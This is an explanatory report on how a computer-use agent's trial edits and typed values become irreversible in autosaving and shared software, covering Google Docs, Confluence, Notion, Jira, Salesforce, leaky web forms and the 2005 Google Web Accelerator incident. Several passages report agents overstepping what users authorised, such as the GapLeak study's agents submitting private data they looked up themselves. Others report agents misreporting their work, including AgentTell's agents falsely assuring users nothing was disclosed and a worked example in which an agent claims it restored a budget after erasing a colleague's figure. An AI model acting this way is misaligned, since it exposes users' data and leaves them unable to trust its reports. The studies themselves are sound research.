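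In the same year, Microsoft's *MC1137593* let administrators stop people from creating new Word, Excel and PowerPoint files outside the cloud. Where this policy is on, an agent cannot avoid AutoSave by starting a new file on the local disk.

An older version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Excel* stated that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, required a cloud file with AutoSave on. *Copilot in Excel tips* now states that Copilot works with AutoSave on or off, and recommends turning AutoSave off to experiment without automatically saving the changes.

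That advice matters because Copilot opens in a mode that lets it edit the workbook. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* explains that Copilot carries out its plan in the live workbook, then checks whether the result matches the user's request. With AutoSave on, Excel could save a faulty first attempt before Copilot corrects it. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that everyone with access to the file can see Copilot's changes once they are saved. A user who only wants an answer about the rent can choose the chat-only mode, which analyzes the data without changing the workbook.

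### Crash protection and the user's choice

AutoSave protects work in a crash and keeps everyone on the same current file. Microsoft's *What happens if I turn off AutoSave?* explains that without it, other people's edits no longer appear as they happen, and that the longer someone goes between manual saves, the more likely their edits are to conflict with a colleague's.

Critics object to losing control and depending on Microsoft's cloud. MrExcel recommends turning AutoSave off by default, because editing an old report and saving it under a new name had worked well for decades. Office Watch's *Why can’t AutoSave work with a macro in a Word or Office* argues that AutoSave could work wherever a file is stored, and that Microsoft limits it to push customers toward OneDrive.

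A program can protect against crashes without overwriting the original every few seconds. Office's older AutoRecover feature periodically saves recovery copies, even when AutoSave is off. Live co-authoring is a better reason for continuous saving, since colleagues cannot see an edit that stays on one person's computer. The case for AutoSave is therefore strong for a document that several people are editing and weaker for a report that one person reuses each month.

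The complaint about lack of choice is fully justified only for the web versions. On the desktop, people can turn AutoSave off for one file or for a whole program, but they have to know about the problem before they start typing. An agent testing one rent figure there can turn AutoSave off for a minute with little added risk from a crash or a conflict. But if colleagues are editing the same budget, the agent's copy may lack their latest costs, and the total it reads may be out of date.

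## Shared documents and published pages that change as they are edited

In desktop Excel, an agent can turn AutoSave off and try an edit without sharing it. Google Docs, which was designed for live co-editing, has no such switch. When Google (2010) introduced its new editors, up to 50 people could edit a file at once, and collaborators on a text document saw each other's changes character by character. If an agent types a trial sentence there, everyone who has the document open can see it as it is typed.

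### How a keystroke becomes a shared edit

In a series of posts, Google (2010) explained that Docs stores a document as a revision log, an ordered list of changes, rather than as a block of text that each edit overwrites. Each change inserts text, deletes text or applies a style to a range of text. An edit adds an entry to the end of the log, and the software replays the log from the beginning to display the document.

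Merging simultaneous edits is difficult because each change refers to a position, and positions shift when someone else types. In Google's example, a document reads EASY AS 123, and John starts to replace the 123, so his first change deletes characters 9 to 11. Luiz has meanwhile typed IT at the front, but John's browser has not yet received that change. The digits are now characters 11 to 13 in Luiz's copy, so John's deletion would remove the wrong characters unless Luiz's browser first shifted it by two. This method of adjusting changes is called operational transformation. If it works correctly, everyone has the same text once all the changes have arrived.

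Two simultaneous insertions follow a simple rule. Suppose the log already contains an insertion of $\ell$ characters at position $q$, and a second insertion, at position $p$, arrives from someone who had not seen the first. The software moves the second insertion to

$$
p' =
\begin{cases}
p + \ell, & q \le p \\
p, & q > p
\end{cases}
$$

The closing example in Google's (2010) series starts with an empty document. Luiz types "Hello" and then " world", while John, who has received neither change, types an exclamation mark at position 1. When two changes have the same position, the one that reached the server first keeps its place.

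| Step | Luiz's screen | Server's copy | John's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luiz types "Hello" | Hello | (empty) | (empty) |
| The server stores it as revision 1; Luiz types " world" and John types "!" | Hello world | Hello | ! |
| John's browser receives "Hello" and moves his "!" to position 6 | Hello world | Hello | Hello! |
| The server stores " world" as revision 2 and sends it to John | Hello world | Hello world | Hello world! |
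| The server receives John's "!", moves it from 6 to 12 and stores it as revision 3 | Hello world! | Hello world! | Hello world! |

"Hello" has five characters, so it moves the exclamation mark from 1 to 6. " world" has six, counting the space, and moves it from 6 to 12.

Each browser shows its own user's typing immediately, without waiting for the server. It sends one change at a time and holds later typing in a pending list until the server acknowledges the previous change. On a working connection, an edit therefore stays private for only about one round trip to the server. An agent that takes eight seconds to react, as in the rent example, cannot withdraw an edit in that time. Because the log only grows, an undo presumably adds another change and leaves the first in place. The posts are from 2010, so some details may have changed.

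### What colleagues receive before the editor has finished

Colleagues who have the file open see the text and a marker showing where the editor is working. Google (2010) let spreadsheet users see which cell each person was editing. In text documents, the marker is a colored cursor with the person's name. It disappears when the agent moves on, but a colleague who notices a marker in the rent cell of a budget might reasonably conclude that someone is revising the rent.

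Notifications can reach people who do not have the file open. Google's *Stay on top of changes to document content with edit notifications* (2022) announced emails that list what changed in a document, when, and who changed it. According to 9to5Google, these emails are off by default, and people turn them on for one document at a time. Google's *Manage your notifications* warns that an email may leave out some changes if there are too many. An edit that lasted eight seconds may not appear, depending on how soon Google compiles the email.

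People can also choose to be notified about every comment and task in a document, or only about those that mention them or are assigned to them, as TechRepublic's *How to get Notifications in Google Workspace Apps* describes. Clicking the button to post a comment is an explicit commit in a document that otherwise has none, so an agent can still cancel a half-written comment. After posting, it can delete the comment but not the emails already sent. An agent that tests task assignment with a real colleague's name may well send that colleague an email.

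### Undo when someone else has edited the same cell

When several people edit one file, the software needs a rule for whose change undo reverses. In *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, Stewen and Kleppmann (2024) compared two rules. Global undo reverses the most recent change by anyone, while local undo reverses the user's own most recent change. They tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, the web versions of Excel and PowerPoint, the design program Figma and the online whiteboard Miro. All used local undo except Miro, which blocks a user's undo when someone else has since changed the same object.

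Local undo is safer for an agent. Under global undo, an agent trying to remove its trial rent could instead reverse something a colleague had just typed on another sheet, which the agent might not have on its screen.

But local undo can also erase a colleague's work if both have changed the same cell, because it restores the value from before the user's own change and discards anything entered there since. For example, an agent might test the higher rent in a shared Google Sheet, and a colleague who has just received the new lease might correct the rent while the agent is reading the total. If the agent then used local undo, it would restore the old rent and discard the colleague's correction.

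| Step | Rent in the shared sheet |
|---|---:|
| Before the trial | $4,000 |
| The agent enters its trial value | $4,400 |
| The colleague enters the figure from the lease | $4,200 |
| The agent presses undo | $4,000 |

The agent sees the $4,000 it expected and reports that it has restored the budget, although it has erased the correct figure. This is a case of state aliasing, because the screen looks the same as it would if the colleague had done nothing. The agent could tell the difference only by pressing redo. In the programs that Stewen and Kleppmann describe, redo returns to the state just before the undo, so it would bring back $4,200 here, but $4,400 if the colleague had done nothing.

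Redo could therefore restore the colleague's figure, but only if the agent noticed its mistake before making another edit, because most software clears the redo list after a new edit. A better precaution is to read the cell again before pressing undo. If it no longer holds 4,400, someone has already replaced the trial value and the agent has nothing left to undo. Someone could still change the cell in the few seconds between the agent reading it and pressing undo.

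Stewen and Kleppmann did not test Google Docs, but Google (2013) added undo to a toolkit for outside developers that used the same technology. Google described this undo as reversing only local changes, even where people's edits overlap. This kind of undo should do less harm in running text than in a cell, because a colleague's words are separate insertions and do not replace a single shared value. If a colleague had added a few words inside the agent's trial sentence, undo would probably remove the agent's words and leave the colleague's as a fragment.

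### What version history keeps

The revision log in Google's 2010 design contained every change, but the version history that users see is less detailed. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* explains that the history panel groups versions and that Google may occasionally merge revisions. If an agent types a sentence and deletes it within a minute, the sentence might appear in its own version or be lost when revisions are merged. A colleague who returns to the file may still see a blue dot on the history icon, which means someone has updated the file since their last visit.

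Google doesn't merge named versions, so an agent could name the current version before it starts and compare against it later. A document can have up to 40 named versions and a spreadsheet 15. As in Excel, restoring the named version would discard newer work, but people can copy an old version into a new file to look up the original wording.

Google Sheets also has an edit history for each cell. It may omit formatting, added or deleted rows, and changes that formulas make. The trial rent could therefore appear in the rent cell's history, but the brief rise in the total probably would not, because a formula produced it. Only people with permission to edit a file can open its version history. The owner can permanently delete all versions that nobody has named.

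### Suggesting mode

Google Docs has a separate suggesting mode, which restores an explicit commit step and gives it to a reviewer. New text appears in color, and deleted text stays in place with a line through it, until someone with editing rights accepts or rejects the suggestion.

Suggesting mode protects the existing wording, but Docs still saves each suggestion and shows it to colleagues immediately, and some may get an email about it. The mode also doesn't help with calculations. To learn whether a budget can cover a higher rent, an agent has to run the formulas with the new figure, and a suggestion beside the old figure would not change their input.

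A computer-use agent types in whatever mode the window is in, which is normally direct editing for a user with full editing rights. The user can tell the agent to switch to suggesting mode first, but the agent may fail to do so. A more reliable method is to give the agent its own account with comment-only permission, which in Google Docs allows suggestions but blocks direct edits. This restriction does not apply to an agent working in the user's own browser session, because it has all the user's rights.

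### Google files on the public web

A document's readers may include people who never open the editor. When someone publishes a Google file to the web, Google creates a read-only page with its own address and updates it whenever the original changes, though this might take a few minutes. A published spreadsheet shows values but hides the formulas, so a reader who saw a trial total would have trouble working out where it came from. In Docs and Sheets, unchecking "Automatically republish when changes are made" stops the updates, but Slides has no such option. Google Sites, Google's website builder, instead keeps edits in a draft until someone clicks Publish.

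Alice Keeler, a teacher, writes in her blog post *Publish Your Google Docs to the Web* that people with the ordinary sharing link see edits in real time, while readers of the published page have to refresh it and may still wait several minutes.

This delay hides most short trials from the public but prolongs the few that it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that Google copied the document to the published page every $T$ seconds regardless of when anyone edited it, and that a trial lasted $w$ seconds, with $w$ less than $T$. The chance that a copy contains the trial is

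$$P = \frac{w}{T}$$

and the wrong text then stays on the page for $T$ seconds. The average exposure is $\frac{w}{T} \cdot T = w$, the same as without a delay. For an eight-second trial and a copy every five minutes, the chance is about 2.7 percent, but when it happens, the public sees the wrong figure for the full five minutes. If an edit instead triggers a copy after a fixed wait, the trial never appears as long as the agent undoes it within that wait.

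### Confluence pages and live docs

Confluence, Atlassian's program for writing an organization's internal documentation, supports both explicit and implicit commits. An ordinary page has a Publish button for its first release and an Update button for later ones. According to Atlassian's *Create, update, and manage written content*, Confluence saves edits to a published page automatically, but readers don't see them until someone presses Update. Other people who open the page to edit it do see the unpublished changes, so for them each keystroke is an implicit commit.

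An agent should be careful when using Confluence's "Revert to previous version" command to remove a trial edit from a shared page. The command permanently discards every change made since the page was last published. Because all editors work on the same unpublished text, removing one trial sentence this way could also delete a colleague's afternoon of work. Confluence shows the changes before it reverts them, so the agent has a chance to notice this.

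A live doc has no Publish button. According to Atlassian's *Create and collaborate in real time with live docs*, every edit is instantly visible to everyone with access, and up to 30 people can edit at once. Readers can switch to a view-only mode to prevent accidental edits, but pressing the E key resumes editing, so the mode is weak protection against an agent that sends keystrokes.

Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, can create both pages and live docs in Confluence. A new page starts as a draft that only its creator can find until they share it. A new live doc appears immediately in the sidebar, where everyone with access to that section of Confluence can open it, possibly before the user has checked what Rovo wrote. The user can make the live doc private only after creating it.

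Software that follows a live doc may receive changes much later than people see them. In Atlassian's *RFC-83* (2025), a technical plan for developers of Confluence add-ons, the first edit creates a new version, which Confluence keeps updating and finalizes 15 minutes after the editing session ends. If an agent adds a trial sentence and deletes it in the same session, the final version may contain no sign of it. One developer who tested the design found that some messages announcing changes arrived ten minutes late. An earlier plan, Atlassian's *RFC-36*, based version history, notifications and search on snapshots that Confluence made after a period of inactivity. With such a design, a colleague could read the trial sentence on the screen even though the search index never contained it.

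Even a trial edit that leaves no text behind may have consequences. In the discussion of RFC-83, a developer described an add-on for signing pages, in which a signature is valid only if nobody edits the page afterward. Another developer worried that the automatic versions of live docs would affect the signatures' validity. An agent that added a word to a signed live doc and then removed it could therefore invalidate the signatures, even though the text was the same as what people had signed.

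Notifications from live docs have also changed over time. In *Why are emails not sent for live page actions?*, Visnikar (May 2025) reported that assigning someone an action on a live page sent no email until she converted it to an ordinary page. In *How to get email notifications for my own actions on live docs?*, Visnikar (January 2026) found that live docs did email other people about actions assigned to them. An agent that relied on the first thread would wrongly expect a trial assignment to send no email.

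### Notion pages and cached copies

Notion is an application for notes and shared documents that can also publish a page as a website. Fruition's *Publish a Notion Site*, which reproduces a Notion help page, states that the site updates automatically as someone edits the page. An agent's trial edit to a published page can therefore become public without a further click.

A trial edit may remain in copies of a page after the original is corrected. In Notion, a page's owner can let search engines index it and visitors duplicate it as a template. If a visitor duplicates a price list while it contains a trial price, correcting the original will presumably not change the visitor's copy. A search engine may also show the trial price until it crawls the page again.

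Super, a separate service that builds websites from Notion pages, stores copies so that the sites load quickly. On its Pro plan, it fetches the latest content after ten minutes, but only when someone visits the site. If Super copied a page during a trial edit, a site with few visitors might keep the wrong text for hours. The site's owner can click a refresh button to replace the copy immediately, but an agent working only in Notion would not see that button.

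### When the document changes while the agent is thinking

Other people's edits to a shared document can also cause an agent to fail, because it chooses an action from a screenshot and the page may change before the action arrives. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied this problem by recording when the screen changed, when the agent received a new image, when it made its final decision, and when its action reached the application. An agent can fail because it never saw the change, it decided from an old image when a newer one was available, the screen changed after it decided, or it acted too late.

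The researchers built five small tasks. The agent has to click a notification before it disappears, click a moving balloon, type a security code that may expire, click a button that a new banner pushes down the page, or follow a trading signal that may switch from buy to sell. They compared three conditions:

- Paused, in which the task waits while the agent thinks;
- Live, in which the task keeps changing;
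- Replay, in which the agent receives the same changing images as in Live, but an answer that was right at the start still counts.

Replay tests whether the changing images themselves confuse the agent. Chen and Wang ran the timing tests only on agents that had already passed a check in the Paused condition, so the failures in Live are unlikely to be due to a lack of basic ability.

On the notification task, the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in all of its Paused and Replay trials and failed in all of its Live trials. It took 5.3 seconds to respond, but the notification disappeared after 4. With a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, success also fell from 100 percent to zero. The model clicked before the deadline, but it clicked where the balloon used to be. An agent that used one model for planning and another for locating targets did somewhat better overall, with 96 percent success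 in Replay and 29 percent in Live.

Chen and Wang then compared three ways of handling a change that occurs while the model is working. The agent can keep its original action, restart the model with a new image, or keep the action and update only the click position or the typed value. The results below show the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
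|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Security code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Restarting took up to 6.1 seconds more, and a drifting balloon had moved again by then. At 2 pixels per second, this delay was enough to make an otherwise certain success a certain failure. Updating took about a thousandth of a second, but the researchers wrote the updating rules separately for each task and acknowledge that a more general method would probably be slower. Updating could not help when the trading signal reversed, because the agent then needed a different action and not just a new position.

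None of the five tasks involves a shared document. The displaced button comes closest, since a colleague who adds a paragraph above the agent's target also pushes the target down the page. The security code resembles a cell whose value someone else replaces. Little in a shared document resembles the drifting balloon, because people usually type in bursts and the text stays still between them. The 98 and 99 percent success rates after a single change are therefore probably a better guide to co-editing than the rates of zero. Taking a new screenshot and thinking again may often be enough, except when several people are typing above the agent's target at once.

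In these tests a missed click only counts as a failed trial, but in a document it can do more damage. Suppose an agent plans to replace the tenth line of a document, and a colleague inserts a line further up while the agent is thinking. The agent then overwrites what used to be the ninth line, and Docs saves the change automatically. Operational transformation does not prevent this, because it corrects for changes that the agent's browser has not yet received. Here the browser is up to date, but the model is working from an old screenshot. The agent could reduce the risk by searching for the words it wants to replace, which works even if they have moved.

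## Form fields that save or send data before submission

Some web forms send a typed email address to another company before anyone clicks Submit. Güneş Acar, a privacy researcher at Radboud University, and his colleagues tested 100,000 websites and found thousands that did this. Schneier on Security's *Websites that Collect Your Data as You Type* (2022) quotes Acar, who called it reasonable to expect a form to send data only when someone clicks Submit. An agent might expect the same, since most web forms, unlike a Google Doc, have a Submit button.

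### What can happen when the cursor leaves a field

Field exit is the moment the cursor leaves a form field, usually because someone pressed Tab or clicked elsewhere. Programmers call it blur, and a page can run code whenever it happens. Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, found code listening for it on 74.5 percent of the 15,000 websites they tested. That code can do three quite different things with what the agent typed:

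- check it, for example for a missing @ sign;
- save it to the record that the form describes;
- send it to a third party, such as an advertising company whose code the site has installed.

A page can check an email address for a missing @ sign entirely in the browser. But it has to send a username to the site's own server to check whether it is free, so even a check can disclose what the user typed.

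When an agent moves to the next field, the page may check the value in the browser, save it, or send it to another company. All three may look the same on the screen. A check in the browser leaves nothing to undo. If the page saved the value, the agent can type the old one again. If the page sent the value to another company, nothing the agent types will remove that company's copy.

### Inline editing in Jira and Salesforce

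Business software often lets people edit a record on the page where they read it, which designers call inline editing. Atlassian's task tracker Jira and the customer database Salesforce handle it differently.

In Jira, clicking a short field such as a task's title opens it for editing. Escape discards the edit and Enter saves it. Clicking elsewhere generally saves it too, so leaving the field is an implicit commit. Tab usually moves focus to the confirm and cancel buttons beside the field first. Longer fields such as the description have their own Save button. These details vary between versions.

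In Salesforce's current interface, clicking the pencil icon beside a field opens the record for editing and displays Save and Cancel buttons. Pressing Tab moves to the next field, and clicking elsewhere on the page leaves the edit pending. The stored record doesn't change until someone clicks Save. Cancel discards all pending edits.

An agent that learned inline editing in one program could therefore make a mistake in the other. An agent used to Salesforce might try out a new title on a Jira task, click on an empty part of the page, and then look for a Cancel button after Jira has already saved the title. One used to Jira might click away from a Salesforce field and report the change as saved while it is still pending.

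Anyone who can open the Jira task can see the trial title. Jira may also email people who follow the task, and a team can set up rules that run when a field changes. Retyping the old title restores the field, but the task's history lists both changes.

### How the Leaky Forms crawl worked

In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) studied web pages that send form values to someone else. In May and June 2021 they ran an automated browser on the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York, to see whether European privacy law made a difference. They repeated the test with a simulated phone browser and with different answers to cookie banners. In total, the browser opened about 2.8 million pages.

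On each site, the browser searched the home page for an email field and then followed as many as ten links, starting with those that looked like "sign in" or "register". Many sites use an ordinary text field for email addresses, so the researchers added a machine-learning model that recognizes email fields from their surroundings. The model found 76 percent more email fields than a search for fields labeled as email in the page's code.

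The browser typed a different email address on each site, with irregular pauses between keys to imitate a person. It then pressed Tab to leave the field and never submitted the form. Because each address was used on only one site, any message later sent to it showed which site had leaked it.

Recognizing the address in outgoing traffic was harder, because many companies encode or hash it before sending it. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from the address. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies that hold the same hash can tell they are dealing with the same person. Hashing therefore does little to protect users from advertisers, who use hashed addresses to follow people across sites.

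The researchers computed in advance what the address would look like after up to three rounds of hashing or encoding. If *e* is the address and *T* is the set of methods, their pool of strings to look for was

$$P = \{\, t_k(\cdots t_1(e)) : t_i \in T,\; k \le 3 \,\}$$

They split each outgoing message into pieces, decoded the pieces in every way they could, and looked for matches with the pool. When a company sent marketing email but didn't appear in the results, they read its code to find out what they had missed. They found that one company swapped each letter for another using a fixed table, and another added a secret string to the address before hashing it.

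### What the crawl found

Senol and colleagues counted only addresses that reached companies known for tracking or marketing. They excluded messages to the site itself, since a site may have a good reason to check an address early. They also give wider counts, which show how much the narrower count left out.

| Where the typed address went before submission | Sites, visited from the EU | Sites, visited from the US |
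|---|---:|---:|
| Any server, including the site's own | 4,395 | 5,518 |
| Any third party | 2,633 | 3,790 |
| A third party involved in tracking | 1,844 | 2,950 |

By subtraction, about 1,750 sites in each crawl sent the address only to their own servers. Some were probably checking it, and others may have been saving it.

The headline counts are small next to 100,000, but the browser found no email field on many of those sites. Where it did fill one in, trackers received the address on roughly 3 percent of sites when visited from the EU and 5 percent when visited from the US. For US visits, the rate ranged from below 1 percent for government sites to 15 percent for online shops and 19 percent for fashion and beauty sites. An agent comparing prices would therefore spend much of its time on the kinds of sites with the highest rates.

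Companies also differed in when they collected the address. The advertising company Taboola received it in one piece. FullStory, which records visits so that site owners can replay them, received it character by character. Deleting the address before leaving the field might keep it from a company that waits for field exit, but not from one that collects each keystroke.

Refusing consent made little difference. On sites with a recognizable cookie banner, rejecting all data processing reduced the number of leaking sites from 202 to 201 in the EU and from 228 to 199 in the US, compared with ignoring the banner. An agent that clicks "Reject all" should still assume that a site may collect what it types before it submits the form.

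Third parties also received passwords on 52 sites, which Senol and colleagues considered accidental. A visit-recording feature from Yandex, a Russian technology company, caused 50 of the 52 cases. Yandex's code included a filter to exclude password fields, but it failed on these sites, almost all of which used the React framework.

### How the sites and companies responded

Yandex quickly released a fix for the password problem. Mixpanel, an analytics company responsible for another case, released its fix within two days. A third company, LogRocket, never replied, and the password leak on the site that used its code lasted more than ten weeks.

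The researchers sent questions about the collection of email addresses to 58 websites and 28 third parties under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 30 websites and 15 third parties answered. Several sites, including Trello and FiveThirtyEight, said they had not known about the collection and removed it. Marriott said it used the information for customer care, technical support and fraud prevention. Taboola said it kept hashed addresses for up to 13 months. ActiveProspect, which certifies that people have agreed to be contacted, said it marked data from abandoned forms for deletion within 72 hours. The researchers also notified 33 sites from the US crawl without making a formal GDPR request, and none replied.

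These answers help explain why an agent can't judge a form by the site's reputation. If Trello's own staff did not know what their login page sent, a visitor could not have found out by looking at the page.

The email addresses used in the desktop crawls also received 290 emails from 88 sites in the six weeks after the crawls, although the browser had never submitted a form. Most of the emails offered a discount or invited the visitor back.

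The crawl missed fields more than one click from the home page and addresses disguised in unfamiliar ways, so it may have undercounted. It may also have overcounted, because some cookie banners block the page until the visitor answers, and the browser may have typed into fields behind them that a person could not have reached.

### What later measurements add

After finishing the study, the researchers found that tracking code from Meta and TikTok also collected form data. Meta's code, the Meta Pixel, was supposed to collect it when someone submitted a form. According to *Meta, TikTok and thousands of major websites are found swiping data* (Mellor, 2022), it instead reacted to clicks on almost any button or link, including a link to the privacy policy. The researchers estimated that this could affect 8,438 sites for US visitors and 7,379 for EU visitors. An agent that clicks a button or link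 to leave a form can therefore send the form's contents.

*Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* (Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues, 2025) found the same behavior when the researchers installed the Meta Pixel on their own test site. Meta's setup screens encouraged site owners to turn on automatic collection, and turning it on selected every available type of personal data by default. In late 2024 the researchers visited 40,150 websites, added their own form to each page and submitted it to see which trackers would collect the data. *PIIxel Leaks* (Bekos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined the Pixel's settings on the million most popular sites without filling in any forms.

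Munir and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2021 test. Working from California, they typed into forms on 15,000 sites without submitting them, and looked for code that captured keystrokes as they happened and passed them on.

| Study | Did it submit a form? | What it counted | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Senol and colleagues, US crawl | No | Email address reached a tracker | About 3% of all sites |
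| Munir and colleagues | No | Captured keystrokes reached a third party | 3.2% |
| Munir and colleagues | No | Third party collected form contents by other means | 14.5% |
| Kieserman and colleagues | Yes, its own | Meta Pixel set to collect form data | About 18% |
| Bekos and colleagues | No | Meta Pixel set to collect personal data | 12.2% |

The 18 percent comes from multiplying the 28.2 percent of sites that had the Meta Pixel by the 62.3 percent of those that collected form data with it. These figures can't show whether leaks before submission have become more or less common since 2021, because each study chose its sites and defined a leak differently. The 14.5 percent, for instance, includes search boxes that send text to a search provider to suggest results, which most people would expect. The last two rows describe what a site is set up to collect, not what it took from an unsubmitted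 form.

Still, the practice continued after the fixes of 2021 and 2022. Munir and colleagues received unsolicited email through 50 of the sites they studied without having submitted anything. They had detected keystrokes being captured and passed on at only three of those sites, so their 3.2 percent figure probably leaves out many cases. Password leaks remained rare, at about 0.01 percent of sites, or one or two in this sample.

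Disconnect's *What TikTok's Pixel Knows About Your Cancer, Fertility, and Mental Health Crisis* describes a more troubling example. When Disconnect, which makes software that blocks trackers, clicked "Reach A Crisis Counselor" on Crisis Text Line's website, TikTok's code sent the button's text and the user's hashed email address. Together, these reveal that a particular person sought help in a crisis.

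### Typing a real address to see a price

Suppose a user asks an agent what a hotel room costs with all fees included. The hotel's site requires an email address before it shows the total, so the agent types the user's real address, intending to delete it afterward. The site includes code from an advertising company and from a company that records visits.

| Step | Email field on the screen | What other companies may hold |
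|---|---|---|
| The agent types the address | The full address | The recording company has each character |
| It presses Tab and the total appears | The full address | The advertising company also has a hash of the address |
| It reads the total and deletes the address | Empty | Both companies still have their copies |
| It closes the page | Closed | The same, and marketing emails may follow |

In the shared budget, typing 4,000 again at least corrected the cell. Here, deleting the address changes only the hotel's page. The address stays in the recording, which may even include the deletion. The agent cannot undo the disclosure, however briefly the text was on the screen.

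A company that receives an email address can also pass it on before the user knows the company has it. In the 2021 crawl, the firm Clickagy sent hashed addresses to up to seven other tracking companies. Munir and colleagues found it practically impossible to tell which company had given their addresses to marketers, since the emails often came from businesses with no visible connection to the original site. A user who wanted every copy deleted would not know which companies to ask.

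Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, measured how far such data can spread. They requested quotes from 105 health insurance websites, using invented people with real phone numbers. Calls often began within seconds, and 6,819 arrived over the next 60 days. Asking to be removed reduced the calls and messages but never stopped them. The researchers submitted these forms, so the study isn't evidence of leaks before submission, but it does show how little a person can do once the data is out, however it got out.

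An agent may also type more than the user intended. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents forms with fields for information the user had not supplied, such as a detail from an old order. The agents often looked it up in the user's accounts or files instead of leaving the field blank, and then submitted other private information too. The rate of unauthorized disclosure averaged about 37 percent across three agent programs and six models.

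Agents told to use only authorized sources still disclosed unauthorized information in 77 percent of completed tasks, and only 30 percent of tasks succeeded. Cheong and colleagues therefore proposed a check that inspects every field immediately before submission and removes whatever the user did not authorize. It prevented over 96 percent of the disclosures in their tests. On a page that sends data at each keystroke or field exit, this check would come too late, so it would have to inspect the text before the agent types it.

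The agent's own account of what it shared may not help the user either. *AgentTell* (2026) studied a different kind of leak, in which a website infers private facts from which option an agent chooses. It reports that in 34.5 percent of the leaking sessions, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. An agent that had emptied the hotel's email field could easily give the same assurance, and would see nothing on the screen to contradict it.

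The safest choice is to leave the field blank and ask the user whether seeing the price is worth giving an email address. If the user agrees, an alias from a forwarding service such as Firefox Relay limits the damage, because the user can turn it off later. Blocking trackers also helps, but not every browser does it. When Senol and colleagues tested Safari and Firefox on ten leaking sites, neither stopped the address from being sent. They expected better protection from the Brave browser and the uBlock Origin extension, which block requests to known trackers, though the crawl also found 41 tracking domains that were on none of the popular blocklists.

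### What accessibility and privacy rules require

Criterion 3.2.2, On Input, of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) says that changing a control's setting must not automatically cause a change of context unless the page has told the user beforehand. A change of context is something that could disorient a person, such as a new window or a jump to another part of the page. A form that loads a new page as soon as someone picks a country would fail without a warning, but a field that saves silently would pass because the page stays as it was.

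Criterion 3.3.4 covers pages that create legal commitments, carry out financial transactions, submit test answers, or change or delete stored data that the user controls. Such a page must meet at least one of three conditions: the user can reverse the submission, the page checks the entry for errors and lets the user correct it, or the user can review and confirm everything before it becomes final.

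Inline editing in Jira probably falls under this criterion, since it changes stored data, but it can comply by letting people change the value back. The criterion does not require the program to announce a save or to delete the record of the earlier value. WCAG's definition of user-controllable data excludes logs and monitoring data, so a tracker's copy of an email address probably falls outside the criterion.

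Privacy law addresses sending data more directly. Senol and colleagues argue that secretly collecting addresses for advertising can breach the GDPR's rules on transparency, purpose and consent, and that a hashed address still counts as personal data. Munir and colleagues compared keystroke capture with California's wiretapping law, which requires the consent of everyone involved, but left it to the courts to decide when it is illegal. Even if a user won compensation in such a case, the companies that had already received the address could still have copies.

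## Judging a click by the web request it sends

A browser's traffic can reveal more than the screen about what a page has done with a typed value. Browsers and servers communicate through a protocol called HTTP, and every HTTP request has a method. GET requests a page or other data, POST submits data, PUT and PATCH replace or modify something stored, and DELETE removes it. A program that controls a browser can read these methods as the requests go out, so it may detect a save that the page doesn't show.

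Judging a click by the web request it sends works only as well as websites follow the rules. GET requests are supposed to only retrieve data, but some websites also used them to delete things, and in 2005 a Google program that relied on the rule deleted people's work.

### Google Web Accelerator and the delete links

While someone read a web page, Google Web Accelerator fetched the linked pages in advance so that they would open quickly if the person clicked. In May 2005, users of the online organizer Backpack reported that their pages were disappearing. According to Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post by Backpack's maker, 37signals, the accelerator had been fetching the addresses behind links such as "delete this". Backpack's server treated each request as a click.

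Confirmation prompts did not help, because a prompt such as "Are you sure you want to delete this?" ran as JavaScript when a person clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address directly. Passwords did not help either, because the accelerator worked in the browser of someone who had already logged in. In the comments under the post, one person reported losing important leads from a company database. Another could not use web mail because the accelerator followed the sign-out link after every sign-in. Not everyone could reproduce the problem, and one developer who watched a server log saw the accelerator fetch only links marked for it.

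The accelerator labeled its advance requests with the word "prefetch", and 37signals recommended that web applications refuse any request with that label.

In *Google Web Accelerator*, a message to a mailing list for WordPress developers, Deaton (2005) quoted two exclusions that Google's help page listed by October. The accelerator did not fetch encrypted pages or addresses containing a question mark. A question mark often introduces details such as a record number, so the second exclusion would cover a link to "delete?id=10" but not "delete/10", which a server might treat as the same command.

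### The dispute over blame

Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval", a rule that Google's help page cited. Sivonen (2005) argued on a web standards mailing list that links with side effects were wrong and that Google was free to follow them. He thought the rule also matched what people expect from an interface. People can reasonably assume that a link is safe to follow, while a button suggests that pressing it may change something.

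David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied to similar arguments in the comments on Signal v. Noise. He said that developers had long assumed automated programs could not reach pages behind a login, and that the standard discouraged such links without forbidding them. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, supported this reading by citing another internet standard, which says "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions when a developer has weighed the consequences. Willison changed his mind after readers pointed out that a malicious page can make a logged-in person's browser send the same GET request as a delete link, so a login does not protect the link.

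Bicking blamed Google in *GWA and RFC 2616* because its program acted as if it were the user. He listed other common links that the program would break, such as those that log a person out, cast a vote, or open an email and mark it as read. The standard, RFC 2616, said that users cannot be held accountable for side effects they did not request. Bicking thought this did not settle whether the developer or Google was responsible.

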